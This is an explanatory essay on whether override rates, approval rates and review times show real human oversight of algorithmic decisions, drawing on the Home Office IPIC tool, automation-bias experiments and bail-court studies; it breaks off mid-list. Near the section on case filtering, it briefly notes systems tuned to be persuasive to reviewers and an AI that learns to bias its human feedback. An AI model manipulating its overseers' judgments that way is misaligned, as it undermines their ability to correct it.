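# Human Override and Approval Rates as Evidence of Real Oversight of AI Decisions

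## What do override rates, approval rates and review times record?

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an automated system and can correct, stop or refuse what it produces. In courts, hospitals, benefit offices and armed forces, a system often proposes a decision and a person signs it off. Many rules treat that signature as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight and argued, from research on how people work with algorithms, that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. People who try to find out whether the person signing still makes the decision often cite three figures: the override rate (how often reviewers reject the system's proposals), the approval rate (how often they accept them) and the review time (how long they spend on each case).

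The Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that sorts the records of people subject to immigration control and recommends a next enforcement step, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. A caseworker views the recommendation on screen and marks it "accept" or "reject"; some versions also let the caseworker put it on hold. The Home Office told the ICO, the British data protection regulator, that staff have no targets for either answer and that the tool only makes recommendations. IPIC applies written rules and uses no machine learning, although *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, lists it among the AI tools on trial or in use in the immigration system. The lack of machine learning makes little difference to what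 a record of caseworkers' clicks shows.

Privacy International, a London campaign group, obtained the training manuals for IPIC. According to its complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a search on one person shows the action IPIC recommended, whether a manager allocated it to a team, its status (accepted, rejected or on hold) and the date the status changed. Caseworkers must enter an explanation to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. Managers can run reports on one type of recommendation at a time, covering a week, a month or six months. The Home Office's data protection assessment suggests that the department keeps each recommendation for at least five years and deletes the other personal data. A later reviewer could therefore count the acceptances exactly but would have very little evidence for judging whether any of them was right.

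These figures are appealing mostly because they are easy to collect. Software produces them as a by-product of the work, offices can be compared with one another, and nobody has to reopen a file. Finding out whether reviewers catch mistakes is much harder, because somebody first has to establish which recommendations were mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery from errors, instead of noting that an approval button exists. Of these, only time is easy to get from a database. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) includes rejection rates and review times among the things to verify, but warns that a high correction rate is not the same as desirable oversight and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

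An internal evaluation of IPIC noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the Home Office's earlier way of working. Privacy International reads this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the rules now selected suitable cases more accurately. The rate by itself is consistent with both explanations.

### Recommendations and alerts

A recommendation is an output that proposes a decision, such as release, deny or strike, which a person may accept or reject. An alert is a warning that objects to something a person is about to do, as when a doctor orders a drug and the prescribing software flags an interaction with another one. People use the word "override" for both: a human decision that departs from the recommendation, or that dismisses the alert. The override rate is the share of recommendations or alerts that people override. The approval rate is the share of recommendations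 or requested actions that they accept, and in a strict yes-or-no review it equals one minus the override rate. (A hold button like IPIC's already breaks that sum.)

"Override" describes different acts for alerts and recommendations. A doctor who overrides a drug alert continues with her own plan. A judge who detains a defendant after a risk tool recommended release replaces the tool's plan with another, which takes some work and perhaps some explaining. If both stop paying attention, the doctor dismisses every alert and has an override rate near 100%, while the judge accepts every recommendation and has a rate near zero. Comparing override rates for alerts and recommendations therefore doesn't show which group of people is more independent.

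Review time is the time a person spends on one case before approving or rejecting it. Software can measure the time between opening a case and clicking, but this may include a phone call and leave out reading done elsewhere. Review time also depends heavily on workload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, which left any reviewer an average of under 15 seconds per answer. Many of the experts still tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

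### Deference and automation bias

A log of clicks records whether a person agreed with each recommendation, but not what they would have decided alone. It therefore cannot show deference, which occurs when seeing a recommendation shifts a person's decision towards it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe one way this happens in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. A judge who sees a high risk score becomes more likely to conclude that the defendant is dangerous, because the score acts as an anchor and draws attention to the facts that agree with it. Measuring this effect requires comparing these decisions with similar ones made without the score.

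Deferring to a system can be sensible when the system is good. Automation bias is the narrower and more worrying tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The term and the worry come largely from flight-simulation experiments in the 1990s by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today (2000) reported on one of them, published under the title *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, as a warning about cockpit design.

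*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a map and gauges for events that called for a button press. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka's team told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

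Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though the correct reading was on the same screen. On average they guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they were not following it out of blind faith. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

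Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error, nor did printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't help measurably either. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed when the aid was silent. These were undergraduates earning course credit in a simplified version of a pilot's job, so the exact rates will not carry over to a courtroom or a hospital ward. But I think a person in any such workplace can have the right evidence in plain view, know that the machine errs, and still go along with it.

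### Approving each case or watching over many

Many systems do not require a person to click on every case. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort human involvement by what happens when the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person's role is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If the process continues anyway, the role is corrective, like a switch. The person can prevent or change an output, but the system can run without them. These roles are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A car has both if it asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate even if it has become routine.

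An absent reviewer blocks every decision if the system needs approval to act, but lets every decision through if the system acts unless someone vetoes it in time. When approval is required, every case leaves a click, so the approval rate at least measures something people did. With a veto system, a reviewer leaves a record only when they intervene, so the log looks the same whether they were paying attention or absent. Baum and Laux point out that watching closely and choosing not to intervene is much of what good oversight consists of, even though it doesn't change the output.

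Baum and Laux reserve the phrase "human overseer" for the corrective role, because they consider a person whose approval the process requires to be part of that process. Green uses "human oversight" more widely, for human judgment when an algorithm gives its output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. The wider usage is more practical, because most approval figures come from people whose approval is required. But Baum and Laux are right that having a person in that position is little evidence of oversight, since someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgment has not overseen anything.

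### Nominal and effective oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally in charge of a decision but makes little or no difference to it. It is effective when the person has the authority, information, time and attention to notice wrong outputs and change them, and does so. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, draws much the same distinction between ceremonial and substantive review, and notes that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough.

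Sterz and colleagues break effectiveness into four conditions, all of which the person must meet.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. It is missing when the stop button does not work, or when the organisation ignores the reviewer's objections by default. Privacy International alleges something close to this about another Home Office tool, which helped review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The tool computed a harm score that set a minimum time on the tag, and according to the complaint, caseworkers had no authority to decide that the score was too high. The tool could recommend an ankle tag or a handheld tracker, but never an end to tracking. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023. People can sense when they lack causal power. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of overseers and a drone crash, reports that participants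 without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see when and how to intervene. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that a user who approves an AI agent's high-level plan lacks this access for errors in the individual steps. Showing the user every step may not fix this, because they can miss the important one among hundreds.

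Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect.

Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Their example of someone without them is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This reviewer's override rate would look healthy. They also suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it. This milder case is directly relevant to IPIC.

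All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They describe the reviewer and the role, not the results of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harms less likely and less severe, and they include the harm that human intervention can cause. The two tests can give different results, because a careful, rested, well-meaning reviewer with full authority may still make decisions worse on average if the system's judgments are better. Sterz and colleagues could reply that such a reviewer lacks epistemic access, but one could learn that only from the outcomes.

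### Three separate questions

People arguing about override and approval rates tend to conflate three questions: whether the person reviewing a decision can change the outcome, whether they respond to the facts of the case, and whether their interventions improve outcomes. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a biased admissions officer can change outcomes but makes them worse, and a caseworker may read every file closely but have no power to act on its contents.

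Unusually, Skitka's first experiment can answer all three questions, because she knew the right response to every event. The students could ignore the aid whenever they liked. They responded to the facts only some of the time, resisting about a third of the aid's wrong instructions. Their outcomes were barely better than obedience would have produced. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always obeyed it would have scored 88, and the aided students averaged 88.67. They got right between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but got wrong about five on which it had prompted them correctly. Students without the aid averaged 83.68. A log of agreement alone would have shown the aided students following the aid's instructions about 92% of the time.

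## What can these figures prove on their own?

Skitka could score her students because she had decided in advance which of the aid's instructions would be wrong. An office that has only a log of accepted and rejected recommendations does not know which ones were wrong, but simple algebra shows how much the office can still infer.

### The arithmetic of an override rate

Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The reviewer overrides some share of the wrong recommendations, the catch rate h, and some share of the correct ones, the false override rate f. Every override belongs to one group or the other, so the override rate o is

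o = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Suppose that each decision is a plain yes or no. Overriding a wrong recommendation then puts it right, and overriding a correct one spoils it. After review, the remaining errors are the wrong recommendations that the reviewer let through plus the correct ones that the reviewer spoiled:

final error rate = p·(1 − h) + (1 − p)·f

With no review at all, the error rate would be p. Review removes p·h and adds (1 − p)·f, so it improves accuracy only if it removes more than it adds, which means

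h / f > (1 − p) / p

If 3% of recommendations are wrong, the right-hand side is 97/3, or about 32, so the reviewer has to be more than 32 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The required ratio rises as the system becomes more accurate. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, it has to exceed 99.

Four hypothetical reviewers each receive the same 1,000 recommendations, 30 of which are wrong. Ann overrides only the 30 wrong ones. Ben overrides 30 at random. Carol overrides 18 wrong ones and 12 correct ones. Dan approves everything.

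| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct recommendations spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 3% | about 1 | about 29 | about 58 |
| Carol | 3% | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Dan | 0% | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Ann, Ben and Carol all have override rates of 3%. Someone with terrible judgment could reach the same rate by wrongly overriding 30 correct recommendations, which would leave 60 errors. Dan oversees the AI in name only, yet he leaves about half as many errors as Ben. A manager who took overrides as a sign of diligence would still prefer Ben to Dan.

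Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, say that researchers often confuse how much people rely on a system with how good the resulting decisions are. They point out that a change to the system, such as adding explanations, can raise accuracy just by making people agree more often with recommendations that are mostly right.

Something very close to this happened in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had established the right answers, and the experimenters picked the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. The participants' override rate of 30.5% looks like vigorous oversight, but most of it came from rejecting correct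 advice (20.8 percentage points) rather than wrong advice (9.7 points). The catch rate was therefore about 39% and the false override rate about 28%, a ratio of 1.4 where the formula requires 3. The participants judged about 64% of the prices correctly, and would have judged 75% correctly if they had accepted all the advice, as Dan does.

The participants used four versions of the screen. The override rate fell from 35% with the plainest version to 26% with the one that gave the most information about the advice, and the catch rate fell from 44% to 35%. Accuracy still rose from 62% to 67%, because most of the overrides that people stopped making had been mistakes.

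### Responding to the facts and improving the outcome

The formula also separates two of the three questions from the previous section. If h is greater than f, the reviewer is detecting something about the individual case, since the two rates would be equal for someone who overrides at random. But when most recommendations are correct, h must be much greater than f for overrides to improve outcomes.

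For example, *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment with Caskade, an automated aid that recommended manoeuvres. Participants followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones, and the researchers reasonably concluded that these people were not following the aid blindly. Their false override rate (f) was therefore about 25%, and their catch rate (h) about 43%. On a yes-or-no task, reviewers with these rates would introduce more errors than they corrected unless the system was wrong more than about 36% of the time, which is the break-even point given by p = f / (h + f).

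The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, sets the higher standard. It interprets effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). Good outcomes here include fairness and accountability as well as accuracy, so a reviewer could fail the inequality and still contribute something, though nobody could establish that from an override rate either.

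An office's log shows the override rate (o), but not how often the system is wrong (p), how often the reviewer catches its errors (h) or how often she overrides correct recommendations (f). This is why the "increased accepted rate" in the Home Office's evaluation of IPIC was consistent with both a better tool and more rubber-stamping. Suppose that Carol's override rate falls from 3% to 1.8%. Perhaps the developers improved the system, so that only 1% of its recommendations are now wrong, and Carol works as before. Or perhaps the system is unchanged, but Carol is tired and her catch rate has dropped from 60% to 20%. Either change would produce the same fall in her override rate, but the first would leave about 16 errors per thousand recommendations after her review and the second about 36.

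The improved system makes only ten errors per thousand on its own, so Carol, who used to reduce the number of errors, now increases it. She breaks even when the system is wrong about 2% of the time. She is no worse at her job than before, but the errors she catches are now too few to make up for the correct recommendations she overrides.

### What a low override rate does prove

The override rate becomes much more informative when somebody has measured p independently, for instance by reopening a random sample of files. A reviewer can't catch more wrong recommendations than the total number of overrides. So p·h can't exceed o, and therefore

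h ≤ o / p

If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. In a batch of 1,000, 100 recommendations are wrong and reviewers make ten overrides, so at least 90 wrong recommendations go through even if every override corrects an error. This limit follows from the two rates alone, so it holds however carefully the reviewers read each file.

A similar argument applies to high override rates. If at most a share p of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override a share o, then at least o − p of all recommendations were correct but overridden. If o is more than twice p, review must reduce accuracy. For example, if 3 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides 7, at most 3 of those overrides correct an error and at least 4 reject a correct recommendation. Or suppose pharmacists establish that 20 of every 100 drug alerts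 are correct, and doctors override 95. At most 80 of those overrides can be justified, so the doctors dismissed at least 15 of the 20 correct alerts.

These bounds depend on an accurate estimate of p for the cases the reviewers actually saw. A vendor's accuracy figure from another population may be far off. In small batches, the number of errors can also differ substantially from the expected number by chance. If 1% of recommendations are wrong in the long run, about 37% of batches of 100 contain no wrong ones, and a reviewer who approves everything in such a batch has missed nothing. But with 1,000 cases and a 10% error rate, chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 100 expected errors and ten overrides.

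A low ceiling on the catch rate also doesn't explain why the errors went through. The reviewers may have trusted the system too much, lacked the relevant documents, or known that their objections would be ignored. When p is unknown, even a 99% approval rate doesn't prove deference, because you can't infer that a person relied on a system if their first judgment already matched its advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

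### Sensitivity and willingness to override

In practice, h and f tend to rise and fall together, because a reviewer who becomes readier to object will object to more of everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing this with signal detection theory, which covers yes-or-no judgments made from uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour.

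In a simple model, every recommendation raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who overrides it when the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong recommendations are more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are in suspicion for this reviewer, and it depends on things like expertise and the information on the screen. Langer and colleagues call the other component response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence for one, which corresponds to the height of the threshold.

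The standard measure of sensitivity, in the simplest version of the theory, is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. Carol's rates of 60% and 1.2% give a d′ of about 2.5, which is quite good. Now keep her sensitivity fixed and move only her threshold:

| Carol's threshold | Override rate | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct recommendations spoiled | Errors after review |
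|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9% | 8 | 1 | 23 |
| Best for accuracy | 1.7% | 13 | 4 | 21 |
| As before | 3% | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Low | 7.3% | 24 | 49 | 55 |

Her override rate varies eightfold although her ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones never changes, so her skill cannot be inferred from the rate. Telling her to "be more critical" could move her from the third row to the fourth, and her manager would think she had become more independent.

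The last column counts all errors equally, but some are often worse than others. If approving a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as overriding a correct one, the low threshold is the best of the four, even though it leaves the most errors. Whether Carol should object more often depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and an organisation has to decide that before it can call her override rate too high or too low.

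Anyone measuring how often reviewers catch wrong outputs also has to decide what counts as wrong. This may be simple for a misread scan. Langer and colleagues extend the analysis to unfair outputs, where auditors first have to choose a standard of fairness. Two auditors with different standards would calculate different catch rates from the same log.

Many things can change the threshold without improving anyone's judgment. IPIC's rule that caseworkers must explain a rejection but not an acceptance plausibly raises it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. In the used-car experiment, participants became more willing to follow the advice when they were shown that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, although the advice was right just as often when the assessments disagreed. The d′ calculated from the average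 rates was about 0.3 with the plainest screen and 0.4 with the fullest, so the extra information mostly changed how often people agreed with the advice.

Estimating sensitivity requires a fair number of both misses and false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that common sustained-attention tasks produce so few false alarms that researchers can't reliably distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a shift in the threshold. Offices with very low override rates have the same problem, since no formula can estimate much about a reviewer's judgment from three overrides in a year.

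### Why people miss rare errors

In the table, Carol leaves the fewest errors when she sets a high threshold for overriding and catches only 13 of the 30 wrong recommendations. When errors are rare, a moderately suspicious recommendation is still probably correct, so someone who wants to be right as often as possible should let it pass. According to signal detection theory, she should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one, which is the same ratio as in the inequality above. Some of the tendency to miss rare errors is therefore a sensible response to their rarity, at least for someone who cares equally about both kinds of mistake.

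*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect even in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When the students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

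A majority vote among several reviewers can miss more errors than one reviewer working alone. Epping and colleagues found that in the 10% condition, a majority vote of seven people missed more cancerous cells than a single person did. Majority voting amplifies whatever the typical reviewer does, so it makes a miss more likely when the typical reviewer misses the error. For example, if each of three independent reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a given error, the chance that at least two notice it is only 35%.

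Mind wandering, as well as a higher threshold, could explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often the minds of 60 people wandered during searches for rare and common targets, and reached the conclusion stated in the title. A reviewer with a high threshold may respond to different incentives, but one whose mind has wandered has no suspicion to act on.

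Most of these people were looking for objects in pictures, without a machine's recommendation, but research on people who monitor automation has had similar results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews earlier work and reports that people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but even then did worse than people doing the task by hand. The catch rate therefore probably falls as a system improves, which makes the inequality even harder to satisfy.

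### What review times can prove

Review times also support a mixture of firm limits and weak inferences. The total hours worked by all reviewers, divided by the number of cases, gives the maximum average time per case. Five people who each work seven hours and clear 4,200 cases between them can't have spent more than 30 seconds per case on average. The true figure is lower if they also answered emails or took breaks. An outsider can often calculate this limit from staffing and caseload figures, without access to the software.

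The average review time also limits how many cases can have had a long review. If the average is 30 seconds, at most one case in 20 can have had ten minutes, even if the reviewers spent no time on the other 19. So if a proper decision requires ten minutes of reading, at least 95% of the cases didn't get one. This bound is as solid as the one on the catch rate, and it also depends on one outside fact, the minimum time the task takes.

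That minimum varies widely between cases. Thirty seconds may be enough to check whether two dates match or to reject a recommendation that concerns the wrong person, but it isn't enough to read 40 pages of medical evidence. The same issue applies to the reported 20-second approvals of military targets. Reviewers may also skim most cases and read only the few that look strange. If fewer than 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who is very good at spotting strange cases could in principle read every wrong one in full and still average 30 seconds per case.

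A long review time proves much less than a short one. The software may have recorded an idle screen, and even a person looking at the case may not be checking it. Mishra and colleagues made their participants view every car for at least 20 seconds, and the participants still caught only 39% of the wrong advice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an earlier experiment in which forcing people to respond more slowly didn't increase the share of rare targets they found. Gaube and colleagues list too little presentation time among the things that impede detection, so a minimum time might help rushed reviewers, but it seems to do little for people who don't know what to look for or have stopped looking.

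Falling review times are ambiguous too, because a log of times would look much the same whether reviewers had learned where the errors usually are or had got used to clicking "approve". In search experiments, people sometimes develop a similar habit when targets are rare and quickly answer that nothing is there.

### What happens before a case reaches the reviewer

All these calculations cover only the cases that reach a person, and organisations often select those cases. Suppose a system decides 900 of our 1,000 cases and sends the 100 it is least sure about to Ann. If 20 of these are wrong and she catches them all, her override rate is 20%, but the other ten errors are among the 900 cases she never saw. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) divided fact-checking work in this way and calculated its human raters' accuracy only on examples where the model's confidence in its judgment was 0.62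 or lower. Such figures describe people's performance on hard cases and shouldn't be applied to all cases. Filtering can also lower the override rate, if a second automated check removes doubtful recommendations before anyone sees them.

Developers may also tune a system to produce what reviewers accept, using clicks on "accept" and "reject" as convenient training data. The override rate will then probably fall whether the recommendations become more accurate or only more persuasive. If they become only more persuasive, p stays the same and h falls. *Can we trust the judge*, a LessWrong forum post, discusses a more worrying version, in which an AI trained on human feedback learns to bias the feedback itself.

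A veto can affect what the system recommends without being used, because people who know a reviewer will reject a certain kind of recommendation may configure the system to stop making it.

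## Do judges who see risk scores still decide?

Studies of American bail courts have come closest to measuring what override logs leave out. Judges decide thousands of similar cases, courts record whether released defendants miss hearings or are rearrested, and some cities assign cases to judges more or less at random.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return to court ("release on recognizance"), set conditions such as supervision, demand money bail, or order detention. In many courts the judge also receives a pretrial risk assessment, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Researchers call either event pretrial misconduct. Most of these tools use conventional statistics rather than machine learning, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi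 (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the checklist Kentucky used to assess defendants' risk between 2011 and 2013. An official interviewed the defendant and added up points for things like a past missed court date or another pending case. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The official then telephoned a judge, described the arrest and the defendant, and could mention the risk level but not the points behind it. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

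In New York City, staff interview people in the courthouse cells and give them a score from 0 to 25, based on seven factors. A higher score means the person is more likely to attend every court date. The tool recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or suggests that the judge consider all options. The judge, prosecutor and defence all receive the result. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which runs the assessment, the report also shows how the tool arrived at the score and recommendation.

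A score is a prediction, but a recommendation also depends on how much risk someone has decided to accept. New York's tool requires a higher score before it recommends releasing a person charged with a violent felony, although such people are, if anything, more likely to return to court. In Kentucky, the legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered 90% of cases, while judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright calculates that to match the judges' existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4, instead of below 14. A judge can therefore agree with every prediction and still override recommendations constantly, because she accepts less risk than the legislature does.

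### How often judges depart from the recommendation

Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared recommendations with decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. Their study, from John Jay College, found that the tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants. Judges often did something else, especially when the charge was serious:

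| Charge | Share released on recognizance when the tool recommended it | Share released on recognizance when the tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 11% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 25% |

Judges overrode 70% of release recommendations in violent felony cases, choosing supervised release in 29% of the cases and bail or detention in 41%. In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed between 39% and 43%.

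These judges are clearly not rubber-stamping the tool's output. They make their own decisions, but they oversee the tool only if they consider its recommendations, and Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had looked at them. The table is consistent with a judge who considers the recommendation and often disagrees. It is also consistent with one who never reads it but sometimes reaches the same conclusion from the same criminal record.

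Some overrides look like double counting. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the defendant had earlier warrants or convictions, or no current address, but the score already includes these factors. In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges released 43% of white defendants on recognizance and 26% of Black defendants, although the tool had recommended release at nearly the same rate for both groups. Adjusting for criminal history, housing and other factors reduces the gap from 17 percentage points to 9.

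Judges also differ greatly in how often they follow recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The researchers could not explain half of this variation by anything they knew about the judges.

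The judges who followed the recommendations most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least. Even so, the defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate, so the stricter judges' additional detentions apparently did not improve public safety. One would expect the stricter judges to have the lower rate, because the comparison includes detained defendants, who had less opportunity to reoffend.

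### What the recommendation itself changes

Albright's study of Kentucky separated the effect of recommendations on judges from the effect of the scores, and found that the recommendations had a substantial effect. Such high override rates therefore may not mean that recommendations have little effect on judges.

Kentucky calculated its risk scores the same way from March 2011 to June 2013. On 8 June 2011, a new law added the recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the official a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. She left out offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the switch to citations would have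 changed the mix of defendants.

She first compared the two groups over time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Her second comparison used the threshold between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are very similar, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail just below the threshold than just above it. Part of this gap came from the different risk labels and part from a difference in earlier felony convictions, but both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 16%.

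There was one more complication, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimated how many had done so from the threshold between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that threshold made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. This suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). If L is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", the 6.2 points include the effect of the recommendation, R, plus the effect of the label in the 20% of cases where it was new to the judge:

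R = 6.2 − 0.2·L

Because the earlier gap was 6.5 points, L is at most about 8.1 (6.5/0.8), so R is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. The recommendation by itself therefore increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low-risk without a score. The share of them given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

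Judges deferred to the recommendation even though it gave them almost no new information about the defendant. The rate of lenient bail rose 15 points from 31%, so judges granted it in only about 46% of the cases where the law recommended it. The recommendation may have changed as many as one decision in seven, even though judges still overrode it more than half the time.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature, which makes release less risky for her. The results are consistent with this explanation and count against the theory that recommendations only convey information. But judges may also have felt that the legislature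 was entitled to set a default, or have found it easier not to give a reason, as may be true of the caseworkers using IPIC.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the same law, found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after it took effect, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Overrides became more common again, but the trend doesn't suggest that judges had learned where the tool went wrong.

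The effect on who left jail was smaller still, partly because many defendants who get money bail pay it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after the assessment became mandatory. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rate would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of 4.

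### Whether the overrides improve outcomes

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges' overrides were good decisions. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The highest arrest score led to a recommendation to detain, and any other result led to a recommendation to release, in most cases with regular check-ins. The report also contained information that the algorithm did not use, including the defendant's race, gender, address, telephone number and detailed charges, and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could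 see most of what the judges had seen.

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The algorithm still influenced their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points exactly where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

These overrides are hard to evaluate because courts observe misconduct only among the defendants they release. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, so her catch rate and false override rate could not be calculated even from perfect records. Angelova and colleagues made the best and worst possible assumptions about the detained defendants and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges might be doing worse than the algorithm.

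They got around this selective-observation problem by using the court's rota. Which judge a defendant saw depended on who was on shift, so the judges had comparable defendants, but their release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. The method works in three steps:

1. Take all the defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. For each judge, plot the share she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
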